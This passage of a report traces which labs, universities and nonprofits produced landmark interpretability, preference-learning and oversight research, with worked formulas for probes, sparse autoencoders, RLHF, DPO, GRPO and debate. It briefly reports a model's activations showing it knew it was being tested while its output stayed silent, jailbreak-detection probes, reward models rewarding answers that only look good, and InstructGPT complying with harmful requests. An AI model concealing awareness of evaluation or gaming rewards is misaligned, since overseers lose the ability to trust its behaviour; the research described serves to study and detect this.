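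Restrictions on publishing may encourage such moves. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 people in these roles for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, that ratio had fallen to about two to one. Tom Hurd, whose company Zeki Data compiled the figures, noted that the decline coincided with the stricter rules. Current and former staff also mentioned better pay elsewhere, low morale and the prospect of shares in companies about to go public, so it is hard to say how much the rules contributed.

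Secrecy is hardest to defend for evaluations, because outsiders need the details to judge a company's claims. Delaney and colleagues warn that companies may design tests that their own models can easily pass. Paying an outside firm to design the tests only partly solves this, because the firm may make them easier in order to win business. Publishing the method would let others see how demanding a test is, although a lab could reasonably withhold questions that would help someone build a weapon.

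DeepMind's reported rules cover several of these cases. Under them, the company could delay a paper to protect users from a flaw that hasn't been fixed, or withhold one to protect itself because the paper makes Gemini look bad. A reader who knows only that a paper is missing can't tell which happened.

### System cards and incident reports

Labs also publish safety findings in system cards and sometimes in incident reports about models that misbehaved during testing or use. Incident reports can reveal problems that no researcher thought to test for.

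Delaney and colleagues left out both because they included only papers. Their count of nine papers on safety evaluations therefore understates how much testing the labs had made public by July 2024.

System cards wouldn't be simple to add to a count of papers, because one card can report many separate tests. Counting the card as one paper would understate the work, while counting every test as a paper would overstate it. The cards also vary in quality, and the company decides what goes into them. In April 2025, Fortune reported that Google had released its safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after the model, and that an AI governance expert called the report "meager".

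## Who wrote the main papers in interpretability

Interpretability is the largest subject among the safety papers at the three conferences, with 657 papers, and it accounted for 24% of the papers in Delaney and colleagues' review of three labs. Neither figure measures industry's share of interpretability research as a whole, and nobody seems to have published figures for that share over time. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* analyses thousands of interpretability papers from the past decade, but its main finding is a gap between developers and other users of language technology, not between employers.

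Title pages are a partial substitute. The papers below date from 2016 to 2026, and most introduced a method that other researchers built on. They are examples of who did what, so the number from each sector has no significance. It is too early to know how much other researchers will use the papers from 2026.

### Early methods from universities

A neural network processes an input in layers. Each layer turns one list of numbers, its activations, into the next. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed a way to check what a layer represents. They left the network unchanged, recorded the activations *h* at one layer and trained a simple classifier, or probe, to predict a label from them:

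prediction = softmax(Wh + b)

Training adjusts only *W* and *b*, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If the probe predicts well, the layer represents the label in a form that a weighted sum can pick out. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probes' error fell from 99% at the raw image to 31% after the last block of layers. A layer can't contain more information about the image than the layer before it, so the network must be putting the information into a more usable form.

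Both authors listed only the University of Montreal and its AI institute, Mila, as affiliations. They didn't need a company's permission to use ResNet-50 because trained versions were already public. According to Barez and colleagues, several groups in language processing were training similar probes at about the same time.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues, all at MIT, examined individual units of image networks in *Network Dissection* (2017). They compared each unit's activity with a large set of labelled objects, textures and colours, and scored how closely it matched these concepts.

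### Circuits

The labs became prominent in 2020, when OpenAI researchers began publishing a series on circuits, which are groups of connected components that together carry out a recognisable computation. *Zoom In* (Olah, Goh and colleagues, 2020) opened the series and dealt with image networks. Some of the researchers then moved to Anthropic and turned to language models, starting with *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The transformer is the design behind most language models.

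The best-known circuit from Anthropic's early research is the induction head, which continues a repeated pattern. Given the text "ABABA", attention heads use the "B" that followed an earlier "A" to predict that "B" comes next.

The labs' contribution looks less original to researchers in language processing. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who work in that field, point out in *Mechanistic?* (2024) that their colleagues had been analysing the internals of language models since at least 2016 and had their own workshop by 2018. They accept that circuits were new in computer vision, but argue that in language the work continued an existing field. Many of the people who took up the newer work came from outside that field, often because they worried about AI risk. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their results on blogs and forums, where many university researchers never saw them. University researchers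 complained that the newcomers kept reinventing published methods.

A list of landmark papers is also less reliable if researchers cite whichever version of a method they happened to read, because the best-known paper may not be the one that introduced it. Activation patching means copying activations from one run of a model into another to see which of them matter. A popular guide credited this method to a 2022 paper, although two other groups had used it in 2020.

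That 2022 paper, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, came from MIT, Northeastern University and the Technion. Its authors wanted to know where GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, stores facts. They gave the model text such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it should complete with "Seattle". They then ran it again with random noise added to the name, which made the right answer less likely. In a third run they kept the noise but restored the original activations at a single layer and word. The effect of those activations is

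P(right answer, noise with one state restored) − P(right answer, noise only)

Across 1,000 facts, noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one state at layer 15, on the last part of the name, recovered 8.7 points. Meng and colleagues then edited the weights of a single layer to change a fact, for example to make the model place the Space Needle in Paris.

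In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced a complete circuit in a smaller version of GPT-2. The model reads that Alice and Bob went to the store and that Alice gave a snack to someone, and has to fill in "Bob". They found that 26 attention heads, in seven groups, perform this task. All five authors listed Redwood Research, a nonprofit, as an affiliation, and one also listed UC Berkeley.

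By 2022, a company had supplied the framework, and a university team and a nonprofit had produced two of the best-known results, using the framework or working in parallel with it. Both teams used a model OpenAI had released.

### How sparse autoencoders work

A circuit is easier to describe if each neuron has one meaning, but many neurons have several. Anthropic found a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by assigning each concept a direction, meaning a particular combination of neurons. The directions overlap, but this causes little confusion as long as few concepts are active at once.

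A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to recover these directions. In the version by Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, it takes the activations *x* of a language model and computes

c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = Mᵀc

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of *c* gives the strength of one feature, and the matching row of *M* is that feature's direction. The output *x̂* is an attempt to rebuild *x* by adding up the directions of the active features. Training minimises the loss

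L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

Here ‖x − x̂‖² is the reconstruction error, and ‖c‖₁ is the sum of the feature strengths. The constant α sets how heavily the loss penalises that sum. Each row of *M* has a fixed length, because otherwise the autoencoder could reduce the penalty by lengthening the rows and shrinking the strengths.

Suppose α is 0.1. If the autoencoder rebuilds *x* from one feature of strength 5, with an error of 0.2, the loss is 0.2 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.7. If it rebuilds *x* perfectly from ten features of strength 1, the loss is 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.0. Training therefore favours the simpler but slightly less accurate description. Researchers then read the texts that activate each feature most strongly and try to name what the texts have in common.

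### From neuroscience to two papers in 2023

The mathematics behind sparse autoencoders is much older than language models. Barez and colleagues trace it to work on sparse coding by the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field in 1996. By 2011, computer scientists were training sparse autoencoders on images and finding features such as edges, according to *Position* (2025).

Olshausen helped apply sparse coding to transformers. *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (Yun, Chen and colleagues, 2021), which he co-wrote, used it on BERT, a language model from Google. One feature picked out the word "left" when it was a verb. A classifier that used only this feature scored 96.5% on a standard measure of accuracy, about the same as a version of BERT trained specifically for the task (96.3%). The researchers worked at Facebook, UC Berkeley and New York University, so it is a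 mixed paper. They were already breaking a transformer's activations into a sparse sum of directions, though they found the features with an iterative algorithm rather than an autoencoder.

Two teams published papers on sparse autoencoders for language models within about a month of each other in 2023. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues wrote one of them, *Towards Monosemanticity*.

| | Cunningham and colleagues | Bricken and colleagues |
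|---|---|---|
| Published | September 2023 | 4 October 2023 |
| Affiliations | EleutherAI, MATS, Bristol AI Safety Centre, Apollo Research | Anthropic |
| Authors | 5 | 24 |
| Model studied | Mainly Pythia, with 70 million and 410 million parameters | A transformer with one layer |
| Training data | About 7 million activations in one experiment | 8 billion activations |

Cunningham and colleagues found that their features were easier to interpret than single neurons or the results of two standard statistical methods, although the advantage was minimal in the model's final layer. They measured this with an OpenAI procedure in which a language model reads examples of text that activate a feature, writes a description of it and uses the description to predict the feature's activity on new text. More accurate predictions give a higher score. GPT-4, a closed OpenAI model, wrote the descriptions,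 so the team depended on OpenAI's method and product even though its title page listed no industry lab.

### Whether the result would have come anyway

Cunningham and colleagues published the basic result about a month before Anthropic did, so other researchers would have learned about the method even if only one of the two teams had published.

But both teams drew on *Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 Anthropic paper that had proposed this general approach. Cunningham and colleagues also built on an earlier report led by Lee Sharkey, who became one of their co-authors, and Bricken and colleagues describe their autoencoder as similar to Sharkey's. If Anthropic hadn't published *Toy Models*, both 2023 papers might have come later. Near-simultaneous discovery is good evidence that somebody would have taken the last step anyway, but much weaker evidence about the earlier steps that both teams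 relied on.

This case also doesn't show that universities would have done the work, because neither paper's title page lists a university. The team outside Anthropic was small and came from nonprofits and a fellowship programme, which are the kinds of groups that safety foundations fund. A foundation could conclude from this case that its grantees sometimes duplicate a lab's work, but not that ordinary academic grants would have paid for the same result.

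The paper by Yun and colleagues is better evidence of the universities' contribution. It presented the central idea two and a half years earlier, as a tool for understanding transformers rather than as safety research. Saphra and Wiegreffe list many other papers on sparse representations of language, going back to 2018, but credit Anthropic's paper with inspiring the flurry of work that followed. Anthropic's name may have attracted attention, and far more people wanted to understand language models in 2023 than in 2021. A result can be in print for years before many researchers use it, so its counterfactual value depends partly on who publishes it and when.

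The larger scale of Anthropic's work may also have helped. Bricken and colleagues found that more training data made the features look sharper and easier to interpret. Still, they studied a one-layer model that a university could have trained, so their advantage in 2023 was staff and computing power rather than access to a secret model.

In May 2024, Anthropic published *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which extracted features from Claude 3 Sonnet. Nobody outside the company could have done this, because Anthropic doesn't release Claude's weights. OpenAI's *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* extracted features from GPT-4. Later papers on sparse autoencoders, such as *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026), cite both.

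Google DeepMind worked on improving sparse autoencoders. The sparsity penalty falls whenever a feature's strength shrinks, so training tends to understate how active features are. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), by Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, separated the choice of which features are active from the estimate of their strength. All eight authors listed Google DeepMind as their affiliation. Outsiders could have made this improvement with an open-weight model, which was not true of the work on Claude and GPT-4.

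### Shared models and tools

Universities and nonprofits need access to a model's internals to do interpretability research. Cunningham and colleagues used Pythia, which EleutherAI had released for research. Others use companies' open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma.

Training good autoencoders for every layer of such a model is expensive, and sharing them saves other groups the cost. Google DeepMind released a collection called Gemma Scope for its Gemma models, and EleutherAI released autoencoders for every layer of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The US National Deep Inference Fabric, based at Northeastern University, runs large open-weight models on shared computers so that researchers elsewhere can inspect and change the activations without needing their own hardware.

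These tools make it harder to say how much of the research could come from universities alone. If a doctoral student uses Gemma Scope to study Gemma, the paper counts as the university's under every counting rule, although Google paid for the model and the autoencoders. A safety foundation gets the student's work for free only as long as a company keeps providing the model and autoencoders.

### A simpler tool wins

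In 2025, probes of the kind Alain and Bengio had proposed outperformed sparse autoencoders in a test at Google DeepMind. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to use the activations of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model to detect harmful requests. They trained the detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 others, including unfamiliar jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its rules.

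Ordinary probes on the model's activations were nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar examples. A detector based on a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data. A detector based on about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on the unfamiliar examples. Further training of the autoencoders on conversations closed only about half the gap.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) also compared autoencoders with simpler probing methods and found no consistent advantage. Largely because of such results, Smith and colleagues gave sparse autoencoder research lower priority. In an earlier update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had named scaling sparse autoencoders to larger models as one of its two main goals. Smith and colleagues still considered autoencoders useful for exploring unexplained behaviour.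 Autoencoders had helped them notice formatting differences between their harmful and harmless examples that a detector could have relied on, though they thought they could probably have found the differences by other means.

They published all this as a forum post because they didn't think the results suited a paper, so paper counts don't include one of the field's more consequential negative results.

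The study by Kantamneni and colleagues could plausibly be credited to several institutions. Its two lead authors explain in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that they did the work at MATS under Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. Another co-author, Max Tegmark, is at MIT. By May 2026 Subhash Kantamneni was publishing from Anthropic. Nanda had listed Anthropic as his affiliation in 2021, and Arthur Conmy, who worked on the 2022 circuit at Redwood, listed Google DeepMind in 2024. Because researchers move between institutions so much, a paper's affiliations can be a better guide to where its authors were that year than to where they learned to do the research. Researchers from different sectors also write papers together. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) had authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, several universities and at least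 half a dozen nonprofits and smaller organisations.

### Attribution graphs and the methods of 2026

Anthropic continued to develop feature-based methods, and in 2025 its researchers introduced attribution graphs, which map how features influence one another as a model produces a particular answer. To build one, they replace parts of the model with an approximation made of more interpretable features. Barez and colleagues think this method resembles research from the 1990s that extracted simple rule-based machines from neural networks.

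The most prominent new methods of 2026 also came from Anthropic. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) replaced the sparse list of features with ordinary text. One language model turns an activation into a description, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method revealed cases in which the model's activations indicated that it was being tested, although its output didn't mention this. Outside researchers would have needed Anthropic's permission to carry out that audit, but Anthropic released the code and trained autoencoders for open-weight models.

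Bergmann (2026) reports in *What Anthropic’s J-space research means for the future of AI* that in early July Anthropic published the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. A Jacobian is a matrix that describes how small changes in one set of numbers affect another. Averaging many Jacobians gives a fixed translation from a layer's activations to words.

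Other researchers were improving the lens within months. One posted a version on LessWrong that was more accurate for early layers. By October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026, *Circuits Updates*) had combined that idea with their own. They sorted activations into groups, computed a separate Jacobian for each and discarded the groups that gave poor results. Kola Ayonrinde led the project through Anthropic's fellowship programme. The public demonstration runs on Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba.

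In another project from the programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) questioned whether researchers need trained tools such as sparse autoencoders. For *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they selected single neurons in open-weight models. Steering behaviour with these neurons worked about as well as with trained methods, but the neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Both authors list Anthropic as an affiliation, although Shone did the work as a fellow. Researchers at a university could have used the same models.

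University authors wrote most of the 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues, which proposes common standards for judging interpretability claims. They argue that researchers have largely assumed, without testing it, that understanding a model makes it safer. A company that has invested in a method has less reason to examine that assumption, although Google DeepMind did so in its report on its own autoencoders.

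Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's team has also since shifted from trying to explain models completely to work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so researchers increasingly have to inspect activations to find out what a model is doing. Foundations can therefore rely less on Anthropic for free work on the long-term goal of complete explanation, and a grant for monitoring tools is more likely to duplicate the company's own work.

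## Who wrote the main papers in learning from human preferences

Early research on preference learning for language models was harder to do outside a company than interpretability research, because it needed large models and tens of thousands of human judgements. Interpretability researchers can often work with a small public model and no human raters. Preference learning also makes up a large part of counts of alignment papers. Alignment training accounts for 457 papers in the conference tracker, and methods for enhancing human feedback made up 39% of the leading labs' papers in Delaney and colleagues' review.

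The papers below date from 2009 to 2026. Like the interpretability papers, they are examples rather than a full count, and most introduced a method that others built on.

### University work on learning from judgements

Reinforcement learning trains a system, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent receives a numerical reward for its actions, and training makes behaviour that earns high rewards more likely. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write down a sensible reward.

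In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009), Knox and Stone of the University of Texas at Austin replaced the written reward with a person who watched the agent and signalled approval or disapproval. Their system, TAMER, learned to predict these signals and chose the action with the highest predicted approval. They noted that people can often judge how well a task is done even when they couldn't do it themselves, such as flying a simulated helicopter.

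Two European groups, at TU Darmstadt and Marburg University, used rankings instead of scores. *Preference-based reinforcement learning* (Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2012) extended their earlier work in *Preference-Based Policy Iteration* (Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues). The researchers pointed out that numerical rewards can be arbitrary, citing a medical study that scored a patient's death as −60. Comparisons are easier to obtain; annotated chess games, for example, show that one move is better than another without giving the size of the difference.

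Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, who wrote *APRIL* (2012), were at French public research institutes and Université Paris-Sud. They were interested in robot swarms, where an expert may be unable to write a reward or demonstrate the right behaviour but can say which of two attempts was better. In two simulated tasks, a couple of dozen rankings were enough to train a competent agent.

### Two labs scale the idea up

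*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied learning from human preferences to large neural networks. Three of the six authors listed DeepMind as their affiliation, two listed OpenAI, and the sixth, Tom Brown, gave only a personal email address. People watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better clip. About an hour of this feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip.

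Christiano and colleagues wrote that their algorithm followed the same basic approach as Akrour and colleagues in France, and described their main contribution as scaling it up. The French group's continuous tasks had four degrees of freedom, while the simulated robots in the later work had dozens. Christiano and colleagues also linked their work to concerns that AI systems might pursue objectives that conflict with human values.

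OpenAI then turned to language models. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models to summarise Reddit posts. People preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had learned only from examples, the figure was 43%. All nine authors listed OpenAI as their affiliation, and they released 64,832 of their summary comparisons for other researchers to use.

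*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to the wide range of requests that OpenAI's customers submitted. The resulting models, called InstructGPT, followed instructions better than GPT-3, the model they started from. All 20 authors did the work at OpenAI, but according to a footnote, Amanda Askell had since moved to Anthropic and Paul Christiano to the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. The paper's citations are missing from Strauss and colleagues' comparison.

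### How RLHF works

Developers usually begin by training a language model on examples of good answers. RLHF then has three steps.

First, the model writes two answers to a prompt *x*, and a person chooses the better one, *y_w*, over the other, *y_l*.

Second, the developers train a reward model *r*, which gives each answer a score. They use the Bradley–Terry formula, a 1952 method for turning comparisons into scores:

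P(y_w preferred to y_l) = exp(r(x, y_w)) / [exp(r(x, y_w)) + exp(r(x, y_l))] = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. If the two answers score 2 and 1, the formula predicts that people will prefer the first answer 73% of the time. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' ratings predicts who will win. Training adjusts the scores to minimise −ln P, averaged over all the comparisons.

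Third, the developers use reinforcement learning to train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. They subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β ln[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

The probability of answer *y* is π(y|x) under the model in training and π_ref(y|x) under the starting model. The constant β sets the size of the penalty. Suppose β is 0.5. An answer that scores 3 but has become 100 times as likely ends up with 3 − 0.5 × ln 100 = 0.7. An answer that scores 2 and has become only twice as likely ends up with 2 − 0.5 × ln 2 = 1.65, so training favours it. Without the penalty, the model could drift towards answers unlike any the reward model had learned to judge, for which a high score may be a poor guide to quality.

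The reinforcement learning for OpenAI's largest InstructGPT model took only 60 petaflop/s-days of computing (a petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion calculations per second for a day), compared with 3,640 to train GPT-3. A university would still have had to obtain a model and pay people to compare its answers. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and rank answers.

The training was also cumbersome. Stiennon and colleagues needed four networks: the language model, a copy of the starting model to calculate the penalty, a reward model, and a value network to estimate how much reward to expect. The reward model and value network were each as large as the language model. The language model also had to keep writing new answers throughout training, which is slow.

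### Anthropic replaces some of the human judges

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues reduced the need for human labels. All 51 authors listed Anthropic as their affiliation, including Tom Brown and Dario Amodei, who had both worked on *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017).

Their method has two stages. In the first, a model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer according to one of a set of written principles and rewrites it. The developers then train a model on the rewritten answers. In the second, an AI compares pairs of answers according to these principles, and its choices replace human judgements of harmfulness in training the reward model. People still judge which answers are more helpful.

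The constitution had only about ten principles. Bai and colleagues wanted to find out whether AI could help supervise other AI. As a practical advantage, they noted that they could change the model's objectives without collecting new human labels. They also hoped to stop the evasive answers that their earlier models had learned to give because human raters rewarded evasion.

### How Stanford researchers removed the reward model

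In *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues found a way to learn from human preferences without a reward model or reinforcement learning. All six authors listed Stanford as an affiliation, and one also listed CZ Biohub, a research institute.

They started from a known mathematical result about the third step of RLHF. For any reward *r*, the model that best balances reward against drift is

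π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The term Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Calculating it would mean summing over every possible answer, so the formula is of little direct use. But Rafailov and colleagues rearranged it to express the reward in terms of the model:

r(x, y) = β ln[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β ln Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term with Z(x) cancels. Substituting the rest into the formula gives the loss for Direct Preference Optimization (DPO):

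L = −ln σ(β ln[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β ln[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)])

Training lowers the average of this loss over a fixed set of comparisons. At the start, the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −ln 0.5 = 0.69. Suppose β is again 0.5, and training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves the probability of the other answer. The expression in parentheses becomes 0.5 × ln 2 + 0.5 × ln 2 = 0.69, and the loss falls to 0.41.

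DPO needs only the model being trained and a copy of the starting model. For a model with 6 billion parameters, the largest that Rafailov and colleagues tested, that is 12 billion parameters in total instead of the 24 billion that Stiennon and colleagues' arrangement would require. The model also doesn't have to generate text during training.

DPO did at least as well as ordinary RLHF in these tests. In GPT-4 evaluations on the Reddit task, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 57% for RLHF's. When people compared summaries from the two methods, they chose DPO's 58% of the time.

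Existing data and models, as well as DPO's lower computing requirements, made this work possible at a university. Rafailov and colleagues used comparisons that OpenAI had released for the Reddit task and 170,000 dialogues from Anthropic for another. Their starting models were already public, and they used GPT-4 for most of the judging. Without the labs' data, they would have had to collect their own comparisons, and DPO doesn't reduce the cost of doing that.

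The funding came from ordinary academic sources. The acknowledgements list a graduate fellowship, a Stanford seed grant for research on AI in education and a grant from the US Office of Naval Research, but nothing from a safety foundation. This is an example of a university producing an important method for training models on human preferences without a grant for alignment research.

### Open recipes and a cheaper form of reinforcement learning

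By 2025, other researchers had written enough about DPO to warrant a survey, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*. The method also worked on much larger models. In *Tülu 3* (2024), Lambert, Morrison and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle, and the University of Washington used it on a model with 405 billion parameters.

Tülu 3 is a complete recipe, including data and code, for turning a raw language model into an assistant. Lambert and colleagues wrote that no developer of a top 50 model on a popular chatbot leaderboard had released such data. They started from Meta's Llama 3.1. On their own set of tests, the largest Tülu model averaged 80.7, compared with 79.0 for Meta's assistant version of Llama 3.1 and 81.6 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Ai2 and its university partner could therefore nearly match a leading company at this stage of training, but only because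 Meta had paid for the earlier, more expensive stage.

They also brought back reinforcement learning, with a simpler reward. For a maths problem, a program checks the answer and gives a reward only if the answer is correct, so nobody has to compare answers or train a reward model.

The Chinese company DeepSeek had meanwhile made the reinforcement learning itself cheaper. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which does away with the value network. The model answers the same question several times, and training compares each answer's reward *r_i* with the others in the group:

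A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If one of four answers is correct and earns 1, while the others earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the correct answer 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes answers with positive values more likely and those with negative values less likely.

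All 11 authors listed DeepSeek as an affiliation, but the first three also listed Tsinghua University or Peking University and did the work as interns. A count by lead author could therefore credit the paper to either a university or the company. A fractional count that splits each intern's credit equally between the two affiliations gives the universities 14% (1.5 of 11).

GRPO spread after DeepSeek used it to train R1, a reasoning model released in 2025. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) attributes GRPO's popularity to R1's success and to the method's efficiency. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) and *Beyond KL Divergence* (2026) together cite about a dozen works that modify or reinterpret GRPO.

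Some versions are simpler still. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) uses a set of rules to check answers and does not penalise drift from the starting model, so training needs neither a reward model nor a copy of the starting model. *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization* (2026) describes training a 1.5-billion-parameter model in a little over 11 hours. This variant scored 6 percentage points higher than ordinary GRPO on maths tests, with an uncertainty range of about 2 to 11 points.

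These papers are difficult to classify. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) calls GRPO an RLHF method, and GRPO did grow out of the algorithms used in RLHF. But when GRPO is used with a program that checks the answers to maths problems, the model learns nothing about what people want. Counting alignment papers by searching for the names of training methods would therefore include a lot of work on mathematical reasoning.

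### Labs scale methods up and universities make them cheaper

The step from RLHF to DPO suggests a pattern in which a lab shows that a method works at scale, a university group reduces the compute it needs, and many university papers follow. If this were typical, a safety foundation could leave a promising method to the labs at first and to academics later.

The conference data are consistent with the last part of the pattern. The three leading labs had an author on at most 232 safety papers across all subjects. Even if all 232 had been about alignment training, almost half of the 457 papers on that subject would have had no author from these labs. Some of the remaining papers must have come from other companies, so the university share is uncertain.

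University researchers were training agents on human judgements eight years before OpenAI and DeepMind published their joint paper. The labs added larger models, paid labellers and a reason to apply the existing approach to language, all of which mattered a great deal.

Companies as well as universities make methods cheaper. Anthropic reduced the need for human labels, and DeepSeek reduced the computing needed for reinforcement learning. A company that constantly trains models has good reason to look for such improvements because they save it money. Students did much of the work on DeepSeek's method, but they did it inside the company. The Tülu recipe came largely from a nonprofit.

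Universities still depend on the labs even when a method needs little compute. A student can test a new form of DPO on a small public model, but only a company can test whether it helps with its own unreleased models, and the company may keep the result private.

### Alignment research or product development

RLHF's inventors had safety in mind. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that their methods were partly motivated by longer-term concerns about misaligned AI. OpenAI's alignment team led the work on InstructGPT, and in the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang and colleagues argued that RLHF is a building block in several proposals for aligning systems more capable than people. They also stressed its low cost, because companies are less likely to adopt a safety method that makes their models worse or much more expensive.

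InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on one test. On tasks where it was supposed to use only the text provided, it made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

The same paper supports the view that this was product development. People preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' requests, investing in alignment was more cost-effective than training larger models. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, an early reaction, recommended the work even to people interested only in capabilities. At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) similarly found in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this training improved performance on almost all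 of their language tests.

A model that follows instructions better isn't necessarily safer. InstructGPT usually complied with harmful requests, and when told to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that a customer might want a model that keeps users on a platform for as long as possible, which the users may not want. In the largest Tülu 3 model, the DPO stage raised the average on general tests from 76.3 to 79.0 but lowered the average on safety tests from 87.7 to 85.5. The drop is small and comes from a single model, but it shows that optimising for preferences can improve an assistant without making it safer.

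Some people in AI safety think RLHF did harm. In the discussion of Christiano's 2023 post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one commenter estimated that ChatGPT had sped up AI as much as an extra $10 billion of investment in capabilities would have, and credited most of its success to RLHF. The opposing view was that RLHF mattered little commercially, since training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. Another commenter thought that someone else would probably have developed RLHF, and that the team behind ChatGPT would have done it or something equally good anyway.

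If that is right, the safety researchers who developed RLHF deserve both less blame for speeding up AI and less credit for making models better behaved. The $10 billion estimate is one person's guess, and it would be too high if imitation had worked nearly as well.

Christiano defends the original work without claiming that all progress on RLHF is progress on alignment. According to *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF*, he described RLHF as a "basic solution" that would free researchers to work on harder problems, such as how to supervise AI through debate. RLHF depends on people recognising a good answer, so it helps little when a wrong answer looks convincing.

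Much of this research is alignment-relevant under the definition used here, which is based on results rather than motives. Its need for safety foundations' money has changed over time. In 2017, nobody was selling chatbots trained this way, and researchers worried about misalignment had reasons most companies lacked to pursue the method. Since ChatGPT's release, any company that sells an assistant has had a commercial reason to make it more helpful, and universities can study the cheaper methods with ordinary grants. Companies have less commercial reason to find out when a reward model rewards answers that only look good, because customers may prefer those answers too.

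## Who wrote the main papers in oversight and evaluation

Researchers in scalable oversight try to solve the problem that RLHF depends on people recognising a good answer. The oversight and evaluation papers below date from 2018 to 2026. Each introduced a method or test that others took up, or tried an existing method with new tasks or judges. As before, the list gives examples and is not a full count.

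### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, suggested supervising AI systems by having them argue with each other. Two systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a person decides which of them said the most true and useful things. Training rewards each system for winning. The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which would make honesty the best way to win.

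Suppose Alice says how many prime numbers there are below a million, and Bob thinks she is wrong. The judge can't count them all. Alice has to give a figure for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of these figures must be wrong too. Bob picks a half whose figure he thinks is wrong, and Alice has to split it again. After about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether that number is prime.

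Irving and colleagues proved that a debate with perfect play would let a judge limited to quick calculations settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes finding the best move in Go when the number of moves is limited. Without a debate, the same judge could settle only problems whose answers are quick to check. They also tested debate on images of handwritten digits, with a simple program as the judge. The program named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time when it saw six pixels of an image, and 88.9% of the time when two debaters chose the pixels.

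"AI Safety via Debate" (2018) has three authors, all of whom listed OpenAI as their affiliation. The work was mostly mathematics, plus an experiment on a small public dataset, so a university group could have done it. OpenAI contributed by employing people who were thinking about the problem at the time.

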